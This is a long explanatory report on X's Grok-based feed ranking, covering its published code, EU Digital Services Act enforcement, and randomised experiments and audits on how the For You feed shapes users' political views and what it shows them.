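A repository can be genuine but out of date. Musk claimed in March 2023 that X's algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025, to the code X published that year, so Social Media Today was slightly unfair to write that X never updated it. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that X publish new versions as the running service changes and mark which parts are live.

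In July, Musk promised to let outside reviewers compare the published code with the running system. Reviewers could run a sample of saved requests through the published code with the production model and check whether the posts come out in the order that users saw. The August release contains no proof that the published code matches the running system.

### What "Under the Hood" tells a user

The label file that X began offering in August is on a page called "Under the Hood" in the app's settings. It is in JSON, a plain-text format meant mainly for software. X said it wanted people to find out whether a platform limits their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see certain posts. According to Social Media Today, X first tested the tool with a random selection of accounts at least a year old.

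A person can use the file to partly answer the question about reach. If they find no labels, they can rule out the most common kinds of restriction for the past month, but not zero scores, because Bax found that X can give a reply a score of zero without labelling it.

Fairness is harder to judge from one file because it depends on how X treats other people. A user with two spam labels can't tell whether that is many or few. Researchers could ask volunteers to share their files and compare, for example, how often X labels posts in different languages. They would need to correct for who volunteers, since people who suspect X of hiding their posts would be the most eager to take part.

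The file doesn't explain why people see certain posts, because it covers what a user has written, and the posts in that user's feed come from others. A page listing the main predictions behind each post in the feed would explain this much better, and X already calculates those numbers.

### What EU law requires of a feed

Regulators in the European Union can demand material that X doesn't publish. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has special duties for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and X is one of them. Several bear on ranking:

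| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of the ranking in plain language |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from the design of the ranking |
| 38 | Offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling |
| 40(3) | Explain the design and logic of the ranking to regulators who ask |
| 40(4) | Give vetted researchers non-public data they need to study systemic risks |
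| 40(12) | Give eligible researchers access to public data |

X's chronological feed probably satisfies Article 38, which requires platforms to offer such a feed but not to make it the default. None of these articles requires X to publish its code, and it released the repositories voluntarily.

Article 40(4) is the most promising route for outside auditors. It doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. They suggest requesting what they could not examine, such as the instructions behind Grok's labels, a sample of stored labels and the settings in force on a given day. X could object that some of this is a trade secret or would help spammers. Those objections are weaker when the material goes to a vetted researcher under access controls than when it is published.

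### The fine of December 2025

The EU has fined X under the DSA, but not for its ranking. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the DSA against very large platforms. Its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) fined X €120 million for three breaches: the deceptive design of the blue checkmark, a deficient public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. According to EU Reporter, this was the first decision of its kind under the law.

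The part of the fine that concerns researchers' access to data still affects what outsiders can learn about the feed. Measuring which posts X amplifies requires large numbers of posts, and X had restricted access to its data and forbidden researchers to collect it themselves. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) puts this part of the fine at €40 million.

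X.AI Holdings, then the parent company of xAI and X, went to court in February 2026 to have the decision annulled. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists eight arguments. The company denies, among other things, that it is a "provider" of X and that Musk and his companies form a single economic entity. This could matter for ranking because the DSA's duties fall on the platform's provider, while the feed's code is in xAI's repository, *x-algorithm* (2026). If the court agreed with the company, regulators might find it harder to hold the company that builds the model responsible for what the feed does.

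X has promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to decide on their applications faster, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 16 July. It has also promised to state in its terms that these researchers may scrape public data, meaning collect it with automated tools, without breaching their contract. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan, and an independent auditor must then check the result. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient, mainly because of its provisions for that audit.

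Bekavac and Palmieri welcomed the plan but doubted that access alone would be enough. They compared what Instagram and TikTok users saw during two elections with what researchers could get through the platforms' official channels. Instagram's follower threshold alone prevented researchers from getting 49.35% of the posts people had seen. TikTok gave researchers 32 of the 186 pieces of data it sends to a web browser. The missing data included moderation labels and signs that a platform had lowered a post's reach.

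If X filtered its data in the same way, researchers could count posts and likes but not see which posts Grok had labelled. Scraping would let them check the official data against real feeds, but X has only agreed not to forbid scraping by contract and could still block it technically. The choice of auditor also matters. Bekavac and Palmieri report that X switched auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of the DSA's risk audits.

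### The inquiry into the switch to Grok

The Commission is examining X's ranking in a separate case, which it opened in December 2023 and extended on 26 January 2026. The same day it began a new investigation into Grok's functions on X, mainly because people had used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and children.

The extended case explicitly includes the ranking model. According to the full press release, which IT-Online reprinted, the Commission will examine every systemic risk from how X recommends posts, including the effects of the "recently announced switch" to a ranking system based on Grok. Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* reported the same. The shorter notice on the Commission's website, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), mentions recommender systems but not the switch.

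X had published its Grok-based code six days before the Commission's statement, and Musk had talked about replacing the algorithm with a "lightweight version of Grok" as early as May 2025. The Commission can't have been referring to Bier's announcement, which came two months after its statement.

X is free to change how it ranks posts, but the Commission is examining whether it properly assessed the risks of doing so and took steps to reduce them. X could therefore break the law by skipping the assessment, even if the feed turned out to be harmless. The Commission can order interim measures before it reaches a finding. If it finds a breach, it can issue a decision against X or accept binding commitments.

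There is some evidence that X's assessments were thin. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok as a risk. The paper is about the chatbot, so the reports may still discuss the ranking without naming Grok. But since X left out its most visible use of Grok, it may well have overlooked the ranking too.

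When Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the Grok investigation, and there was no sign of a finding on the ranking either. The Commission has moved faster against X's competitor TikTok. In November, it provisionally found that TikTok's recommender system breaks the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok can still contest this, but the finding shows that the Commission is willing to treat the ranking of a feed as a breach in itself.

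In January 2025 the Commission also ordered X to preserve documents about its recommender systems and changes to its algorithms, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. A year later it extended the order to cover Grok until the end of 2026. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, explained in GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* that the Commission doubted X's compliance and needed to be able to request its internal documents. Documents from 2025 and 2026 should show when Phoenix took over the feed, which X's public statements leave unclear. The order expires within weeks unless the Commission renews it.

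France is pursuing X under criminal law. By March 2026, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, French prosecutors suspected, among other things, that Musk had encouraged the controversy over Grok's deepfakes to inflate X's value. Prosecutors would not need to establish how X ranks posts to prove this.

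## Experiments on the effects of feed ranking

The published code shows which posts X's ranking favours, but not how those posts affect readers. To measure the effects, researchers assign people to different feeds at random. If the groups are large enough, a difference that appears between them later probably comes from the feed. Comparing people who already use For You with people who avoid it wouldn't show whether the feed changed their opinions, because the two groups may have disagreed to begin with.

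### The 2023 experiment on For You

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment on X's own ranking. Nature published the paper in February 2026, but the researchers ran the experiment between July and September 2023, without X's involvement. The polling firm YouGov recruited people in the United States who said they used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to For You or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of those recruited, 4,965 completed surveys before and after this period.

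Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used For You and 24% used the chronological feed. Random assignment therefore let the researchers separately measure the effect of turning the ranking on, among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off, among the 3,759 who started on For You.

The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed. None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant.

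| Outcome | Ranking switched on | 95% confidence interval | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
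| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | +2.3 | −0.1 to 4.8 | −0.7 |

The direction of the political effects is clearer than their size. The For You feed could have changed opinions of the Trump investigations by anywhere from less than one point to more than ten. Testing many questions raises the risk that one will show an effect by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into a single index. Switching the ranking on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move someone from the exact middle of a group to being more conservative than about 55% of the group.

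The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel about their own party than the other). The researchers suggested in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Republicans and independents appeared to account for most of the shift in opinions, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

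*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an earlier and shorter experiment than the one in *Nature*, restricted users to one of X's two feeds for a week. This significantly affected their behaviour but had little effect on their overall perceptions of the platform. The two studies asked different questions, so their results don't conflict.

### Why switching the ranking off changed so little

Philine Widmer, who co-wrote the Nature study, told PsyPost that the team had not expected the effects to run so clearly in one direction (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). Switching For You on shifted users' political opinions, but switching it off did not measurably move them back. A small sample can't explain this, because the experiment on switching off had three times as many people as the one on switching on. If leaving For You had reversed the effect of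 joining it, the index of political opinions would have moved by about −0.12. The measured change was +0.017 (P = 0.453), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. For You includes posts from accounts that users don't follow, and some users follow the ones they like, whose posts then also appear in their chronological feed. Someone who has used For You for years may already follow many accounts it recommended, so switching it off removes only part of its influence.

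To test this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants would have seen at the end of the experiment. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who had spent seven weeks on For You would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not. No such difference existed before the experiment.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. The 3.7-point rise in following a conservative account amounts to about ten extra people. The researchers didn't assign anyone to follow particular accounts, so they can't be sure that the new follows caused the change in opinions.

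If the explanation is right, it could account for why researchers working with Meta found no detectable change in political attitudes when they moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. They had only switched the ranking off, which had no political effect on X either.

Leaving For You may not reliably reduce engagement. In the Nature study, it lowered an index of engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found in a simulation that a chronological feed cut retweets by 1.5 per user on average but increased engagement in about a third of the months covered.

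### Objections to the experiment

The participants had chosen their original feeds, and people who choose a chronological feed may be unusual. Those who did were slightly older than the For You users, more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted the two groups to match on such traits and still found that only switching the ranking on had an effect. They accept that they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who had avoided For You, but it can't show directly what For You had already done to the much larger group who used it by default.

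Some participants didn't stay on their assigned feed, though about 85% said they had used it always or most of the time. The researchers could check this for participants who installed a browser extension, and 89% of them were on the assigned feed. People who ignored their assignment would make the two groups more alike, which would probably hide part of an effect rather than create one. The results were similar when the researchers kept only participants whose feed they had confirmed.

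Dropouts could have been a more serious problem if people who disliked a conservative feed had left the study. Of those who had to change feeds, 22.7% dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much the results could change under extreme assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropouts did not explain the findings. Participants could also tell which feed they were using, but knowing this seems unlikely to have lowered their opinion of Zelensky.

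The political direction of the result is the hardest part to generalise. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that the ranking promoted engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. In another country, the same kind of ranking could favour the other side. Gauthier and colleagues agree that their findings are specific to the platform and the period, and add that occasional users would probably change less than the active users they studied.

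### Reordering feeds with a language model

The Nature study compared whole feeds, so it can't show which posts changed people's opinions. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested one kind of post directly, using a language model to read and reorder X's For You feed. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the method and results in detail.

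The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as polarizing and made up 10.6% of the average feed.

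After three days without changes, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved polarizing posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted polarizing posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed in X's order.

People who saw fewer polarizing posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more of them felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in polarization in the US. Polarizing posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this effect was gone by the final survey. About 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few of them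 could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This experiment is the closest published test of what Musk promised in 2025, a language model that reads posts and changes the feed accordingly. People became warmer or colder towards their opponents depending on how the researchers used the model's labels, even though the model and its definition of a polarizing post stayed the same. Grok's effect on users would likewise depend on its instructions and on the rules that use its answers. Piccardi and colleagues tested none of the labels X uses, such as spam or reply bait.

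*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five other ways of changing feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit at the same time, with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. Some versions moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, while others added news or posts likely to interest both parties. Together, the five versions reduced a measure of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

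That result is small and would be weak evidence on its own. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance. If none of them had changed and the tests were independent, there would still have been a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. But estimated polarization was lower with all five versions, which is consistent with Piccardi and colleagues' result. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from X, because the extension changed all three platforms for each person.

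On average, the experiment's changes to people's feeds reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes a day, so X's ranking at the time was not maximizing desktop use. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall with the new feeds. Adding news reduced polarization the most, but it was also one of the two versions that worsened people's experiences the most.

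### Feeds ranked by what users say they want

Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose, in a paper presented at a conference in April 2026. They used a list of 19 human values from psychology, such as achievement, caring and novelty. A language model judged how strongly each post expressed each value, and users set how much each value should count:

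score = Σ (user's weight for a value × strength of that value in the post)

This has the same form as X's formula, but it scores the values a post expresses instead of what the user is likely to do with it. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the researchers reordered participants' X feeds this way and showed each person the new order next to X's order, without saying which was which. People could recognise the feed that matched their values, although it became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

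The new feeds barely resembled X's. Their average similarity was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The two feeds would put a random pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Recognising a feed does not show that someone would prefer it over months of use, and the researchers did not test whether it changed anyone's opinions.

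Two other studies suggest that people need help to say what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that people on Bluesky, a smaller social network, preferred feeds built from an interview about their wishes to feeds built from their own written descriptions. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a tool that asks YouTube Shorts viewers about their preferences as they scroll. Over ten days, 49% of the videos it showed were ones people wanted to see, compared with 20% for a version that waited for users to make changes themselves. Users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average with the prompts and 0.14 times without them. The study had only 15 participants, so the exact figures mean little, but such a wide gap suggests that people might set their preferences once and forget them if given sliders like the ones X showed in June.

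*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that ranking by users' stated preferences reduced hostile posts but might reinforce echo chambers.

### How far the results apply to the Grok-based ranker

No known randomised trial has tested the Grok-based ranker on X's users. Participants in the Nature study used the system built around Twitter's heavy ranker, more than two years before X published its Grok-based code. The experiments that used language models to reorder X feeds also started from feeds made before that release.

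The Nature study's finding that the feed affects people by changing whom they follow is the one most likely to still apply. For You still shows posts from accounts that users don't follow, and users can still follow those accounts. X's formula now also gives points for a predicted follow, which was not among the 2023 weights listed earlier. The new system could therefore have a stronger lasting effect on whom people follow, but we can't tell from the formula whether those accounts would be conservative, liberal or not political.

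The experiment would be harder to repeat today because the Following feed is no longer chronological by default. The researchers would have to make sure that the comparison group had changed the setting. Even a perfect repeat would measure the effect of For You as a whole. To isolate Grok's effect, X would have to assign some users to the old ranker and others to the new one, while keeping the ranking weights and hand-written rules as similar as possible.

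X also changes the ranking faster than researchers can publish. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, said that a study of ragebait no longer described the feed. In a post included in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), he said that X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July and claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The bonus in the August code multiplies the weight on predicted replies to those posts by four, not 15. No one can check the claimed fall in ragebait unless X publishes its own test results.

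A faster method is to replace the human participants with AI agents. In *Using Agents to Automate Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues built agents that browse a social media platform as people described in US survey data. Because the researchers set each agent's personality in advance, they can separate how a platform responds to a user's identity from how it responds to behaviour. Such agents could test a new version of For You soon after X releases it, but they can't show whether the feed changes a person's opinions.

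## Measurements of what X's feed shows people

Researchers measure what For You selects by comparing the posts it shows people with other posts the same people could have seen, usually those in their chronological feeds. Two such studies came out in the summer of 2026, but both used feeds recorded in autumn 2024, more than a year before X released its Grok-based code.

### The values For You promoted in 2024

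In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared what For You promoted with what its users say they care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered questions about the same 19 human values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used, and installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds.

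The researchers used a language model trained on human ratings to label the values each post expressed. They then estimated whether expressing each value made a post from a followed account more or less likely to appear in For You. They left out posts from accounts users don't follow, so the study covers only part of what For You shows.

For You promoted posts expressing respect for rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing caring or concern for everyone. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had found that X's feeds prioritised individualistic values. The newer study also found a slight overall lean towards individualistic values, but the group of values that For You promoted most, which includes tradition and security, is collectivist.

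To compare this pattern with each person's own values, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of values, 19, and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two lists. Identical lists give 1, reversed lists give −1, and unrelated lists give about 0. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30 on average, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values that For You promoted scored −0.15 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.13).

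A correlation of −0.15 is weak. It means the feed's order of two values picked at random would match the user's about 45% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 60% for the accounts people followed.

The results differed by party:

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values For You promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values For You promoted, repeat study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
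| Values users thought For You promoted | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The gap between the parties is more certain than the result for Republicans, which changed sign when the researchers repeated the study. Users from both parties thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

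404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that X served Democrats more ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry. The study it covered didn't measure ragebait or how provocative posts were, and whether a post clashes with someone's values doesn't determine whether it angers them. The researchers also seem to have compared every user with the same average list of promoted values. If so, the gap between the parties shows that this list suited Republicans better, not that X gave Democrats a different selection.

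### Replies as a possible cause

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the mismatch. Likes and reposts can't easily explain it, because people mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that didn't match theirs. If the ranker learned from those replies and weighted predicted replies heavily, it would show Democrats more such posts, which would draw more replies.

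There is little direct evidence for this loop. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people within a day of collecting their feeds. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The researchers also relied on the 2023 weights, in which a reply counted as much as 27 likes, although X hadn't published the weights it used in 2024. They say future studies need to test the explanation with an experiment.

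It's also unclear why the mismatch was larger for Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing posts, or that Democrats might be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with. Both explanations could be true, and the study offers some support for the first, since the posts with the most engagement across X tended to express values closer to those of Republicans.

Stanford's own account of the research, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table contradicts this for likes and reposts, which made up most engagement, and for Republicans' replies.

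*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) treats replies and quotes as evidence of thought because they take more effort than likes. The paper examined posts about the 2024 US election that linked to news sites. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement with low-credibility sources and 46% with high-credibility sources.

Li and Gao then simulated Twitter's 2023 algorithm. Changing the ranking weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. A rule that held back posts with too few predicted replies and quotes did reduce it. On a real platform, such a rule might reduce misinformation but give people more reason to start arguments. To avoid this, a ranker would need to distinguish thoughtful replies from angry ones, which a language model could help it do.

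### What users thought of their feeds in 2023

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues recorded the first ten posts in the ranked feed of each of 806 Twitter users, and the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. Participants rated the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more posts like them. The results appear in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

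The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological posts in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Rating | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed was slightly better at showing people posts they wanted, but its political posts were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and people wanted them less. It also showed more posts hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, and made people feel worse about their opponents. Ranked posts made readers slightly happier as well as angrier, so the ranking seems to have favoured posts that provoked strong reactions of several kinds.

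Milli and colleagues ranked about 20 posts for each person by what that person wanted to see. The top ten then contained less hostility, mainly because they included fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform has thousands of posts to choose from, so it might find some from opponents that people would welcome.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. If the ranked feed had already led participants to follow angrier accounts, comparing it with the chronological feed would understate its effect.

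### Test accounts around the 2024 election

Test accounts avoid some of this problem, because researchers can create them without any history. Before the 2024 election, the Wall Street Journal set up accounts with no interest in politics in five US states and recorded what For You showed them. According to To Vima's *X algorithm feeds users political content whether they want it or not*, fewer than a third of the different posts were political, but X repeated them so often that they made up about half of what it showed the accounts. X had said that politics was a small percentage of what users see. Both could be true, since the ranker has little information about new accounts and X may have been describing established users.

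*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which used the AI agents described in the previous section. From 5 to 28 November 2024, 1,120 agents, with 14 different personalities among them, browsed both feeds on X and collected more than 200,000 views of posts.

For You showed the agents more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the Following feed did. It boosted right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning agents, but did not significantly boost left-leaning posts overall and showed them less often to right-leaning agents. This fits the Nature experiment, in which, according to Nature Asia (2026), For You showed more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets.

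The agents could like posts, follow authors and read replies, but not write them. So a user can get a more toxic feed without arguing with strangers, although the ranker may have learned from other people's arguments. The researchers also gave accounts with the same personality different ages, genders or locations. On average this made little difference, but it changed the feeds of some personalities more often than chance would predict.

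These results date from a few weeks after Republicans won a presidential election, when conservative posts may have been unusually popular. Real users also have years of history that the agents lacked.

### A count from the Grok-based feed

Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of the feed since X switched to the Grok-based ranker. One much weaker count comes from Sacha Roytman of the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, whose post Szántó (2026) shared on 25 November. Roytman's team captured Roytman's own feed six times over two days:

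| Source of posts | Posts, without advertisements | Antisemitic, by the team's count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts Roytman follows | 709 | 20 | 2.8% |
| Other accounts | 2,101 | 756 | 36% |

The difference is large enough to suggest that X's recommendations, rather than Roytman's choice of accounts, brought in most of these posts. But Roytman's behaviour may have influenced the recommendations. Phoenix learns from which posts people stop to read and reply to, and someone who campaigns against antisemitism may spend a lot of time on antisemitic posts. Recommending more of them for that reason would still be a serious fault in the ranking, but people with other habits might see almost none.

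The team also decided for itself which posts counted as antisemitic. A stronger test would use many accounts, including some that never interact with such posts, and have people label the posts without knowing which feed they came from.

About 75% of the posts came from accounts Roytman doesn't follow, compared with an average of about half on Twitter in 2023. Posts from accounts a user doesn't follow can therefore fill most of a feed even though X gives them a lower multiplier, but one person's feed isn't enough to tell whether the average has risen.

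### Complaints and X's own diagnosis

Users have complained of similar problems, but their complaints can't show how common those problems are. Andrej Karpathy wrote in June that X had become more aggressive, but his account is very prominent and probably attracts far more strangers than most. Roboin, a blogger who develops tools for X users, complained that For You had become organised around topics and rarely showed posts from friends. Roboin used separate lists of accounts to find those posts.

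Musk told Karpathy that the algorithm needed a "complete overhaul", which admitted a problem without identifying it. Bier was more specific, saying that X shouldn't optimize only for consumption, because strong content brings people in but emotional connection keeps them there. X's July boost for friends' posts followed from this concern. In *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, Hutchinson (2026) thought X shouldn't have needed the change.

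In August, Bier replied to the study by Epstein and colleagues. "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor," he wrote, adding that X had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait. By his account, the problem lasted until the July change, months after X published its Grok-based ranker.

This is the best available evidence that the new ranker has the same fault Epstein and colleagues suspected in the old one. Bier had access to X's internal data and little reason to invent a problem that arose while he was in charge. He had more reason to exaggerate how well the fix worked, and he didn't explain how X defines ragebait.

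### What a rise in activity can show

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) lists a statement in which Musk reported continued improvements in posting activity and feed quality, but its summary of the statement contains no figures.

More posting wouldn't show that people like the feed better. People can also post more because of an election or a World Cup, with no change to the ranking, or because the feed starts more arguments. Time spent on the platform has a similar weakness. Milli and colleagues note that people in Twitter's internal experiments spent longer with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, but participants in their own study were less likely to want the political posts in the ranked feed than those in the chronological one.

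X could make a better case by randomly assigning users to the old or new ranker, asking both groups whether they wanted the posts they saw, and checking how many people in each group were still using X months later.

### Why a drop in one account's reach proves little

People can't directly observe how a new ranker affects views of their own posts, though many judge it by what happens to those posts. Suppose an author's posts averaged 10,000 views in the month before a change and 6,000 in the month after. The effect of the change is the difference between 6,000 and the average the later posts would have got that month under the old ranker, which nobody can observe.

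Several other things could explain the drop. The author's topic may have gone out of fashion, followers may have spent less time on X, or one very popular post may have raised the earlier average. X may also have labelled the account or included it in an experiment. Because people read only so many posts a day, even a ranker that pleased every reader would shift views from some authors to others. Authors who lose views are more likely to say so publicly than authors who gain them.

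A comparison with similar accounts would help. If their views fell from 10,000 to 6,500, most of the author's loss wasn't specific to that account. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the ranker caused the general fall, since all the accounts went through the same month and the same change.

X could find out with the same randomised comparison. If the author's posts got nine views per 1,000 readers with the old ranker and six with the new one, and the groups were large enough to rule out chance, the new ranker would have cut the author's reach by a third.

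Outsiders can't assign X's users to different rankers. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) argues that audits without that control should report only limited, correlational conclusions. It also describes a 2022 study of Twitter's algorithm in which the platform did assign users randomly. That study found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, but found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified that politician.
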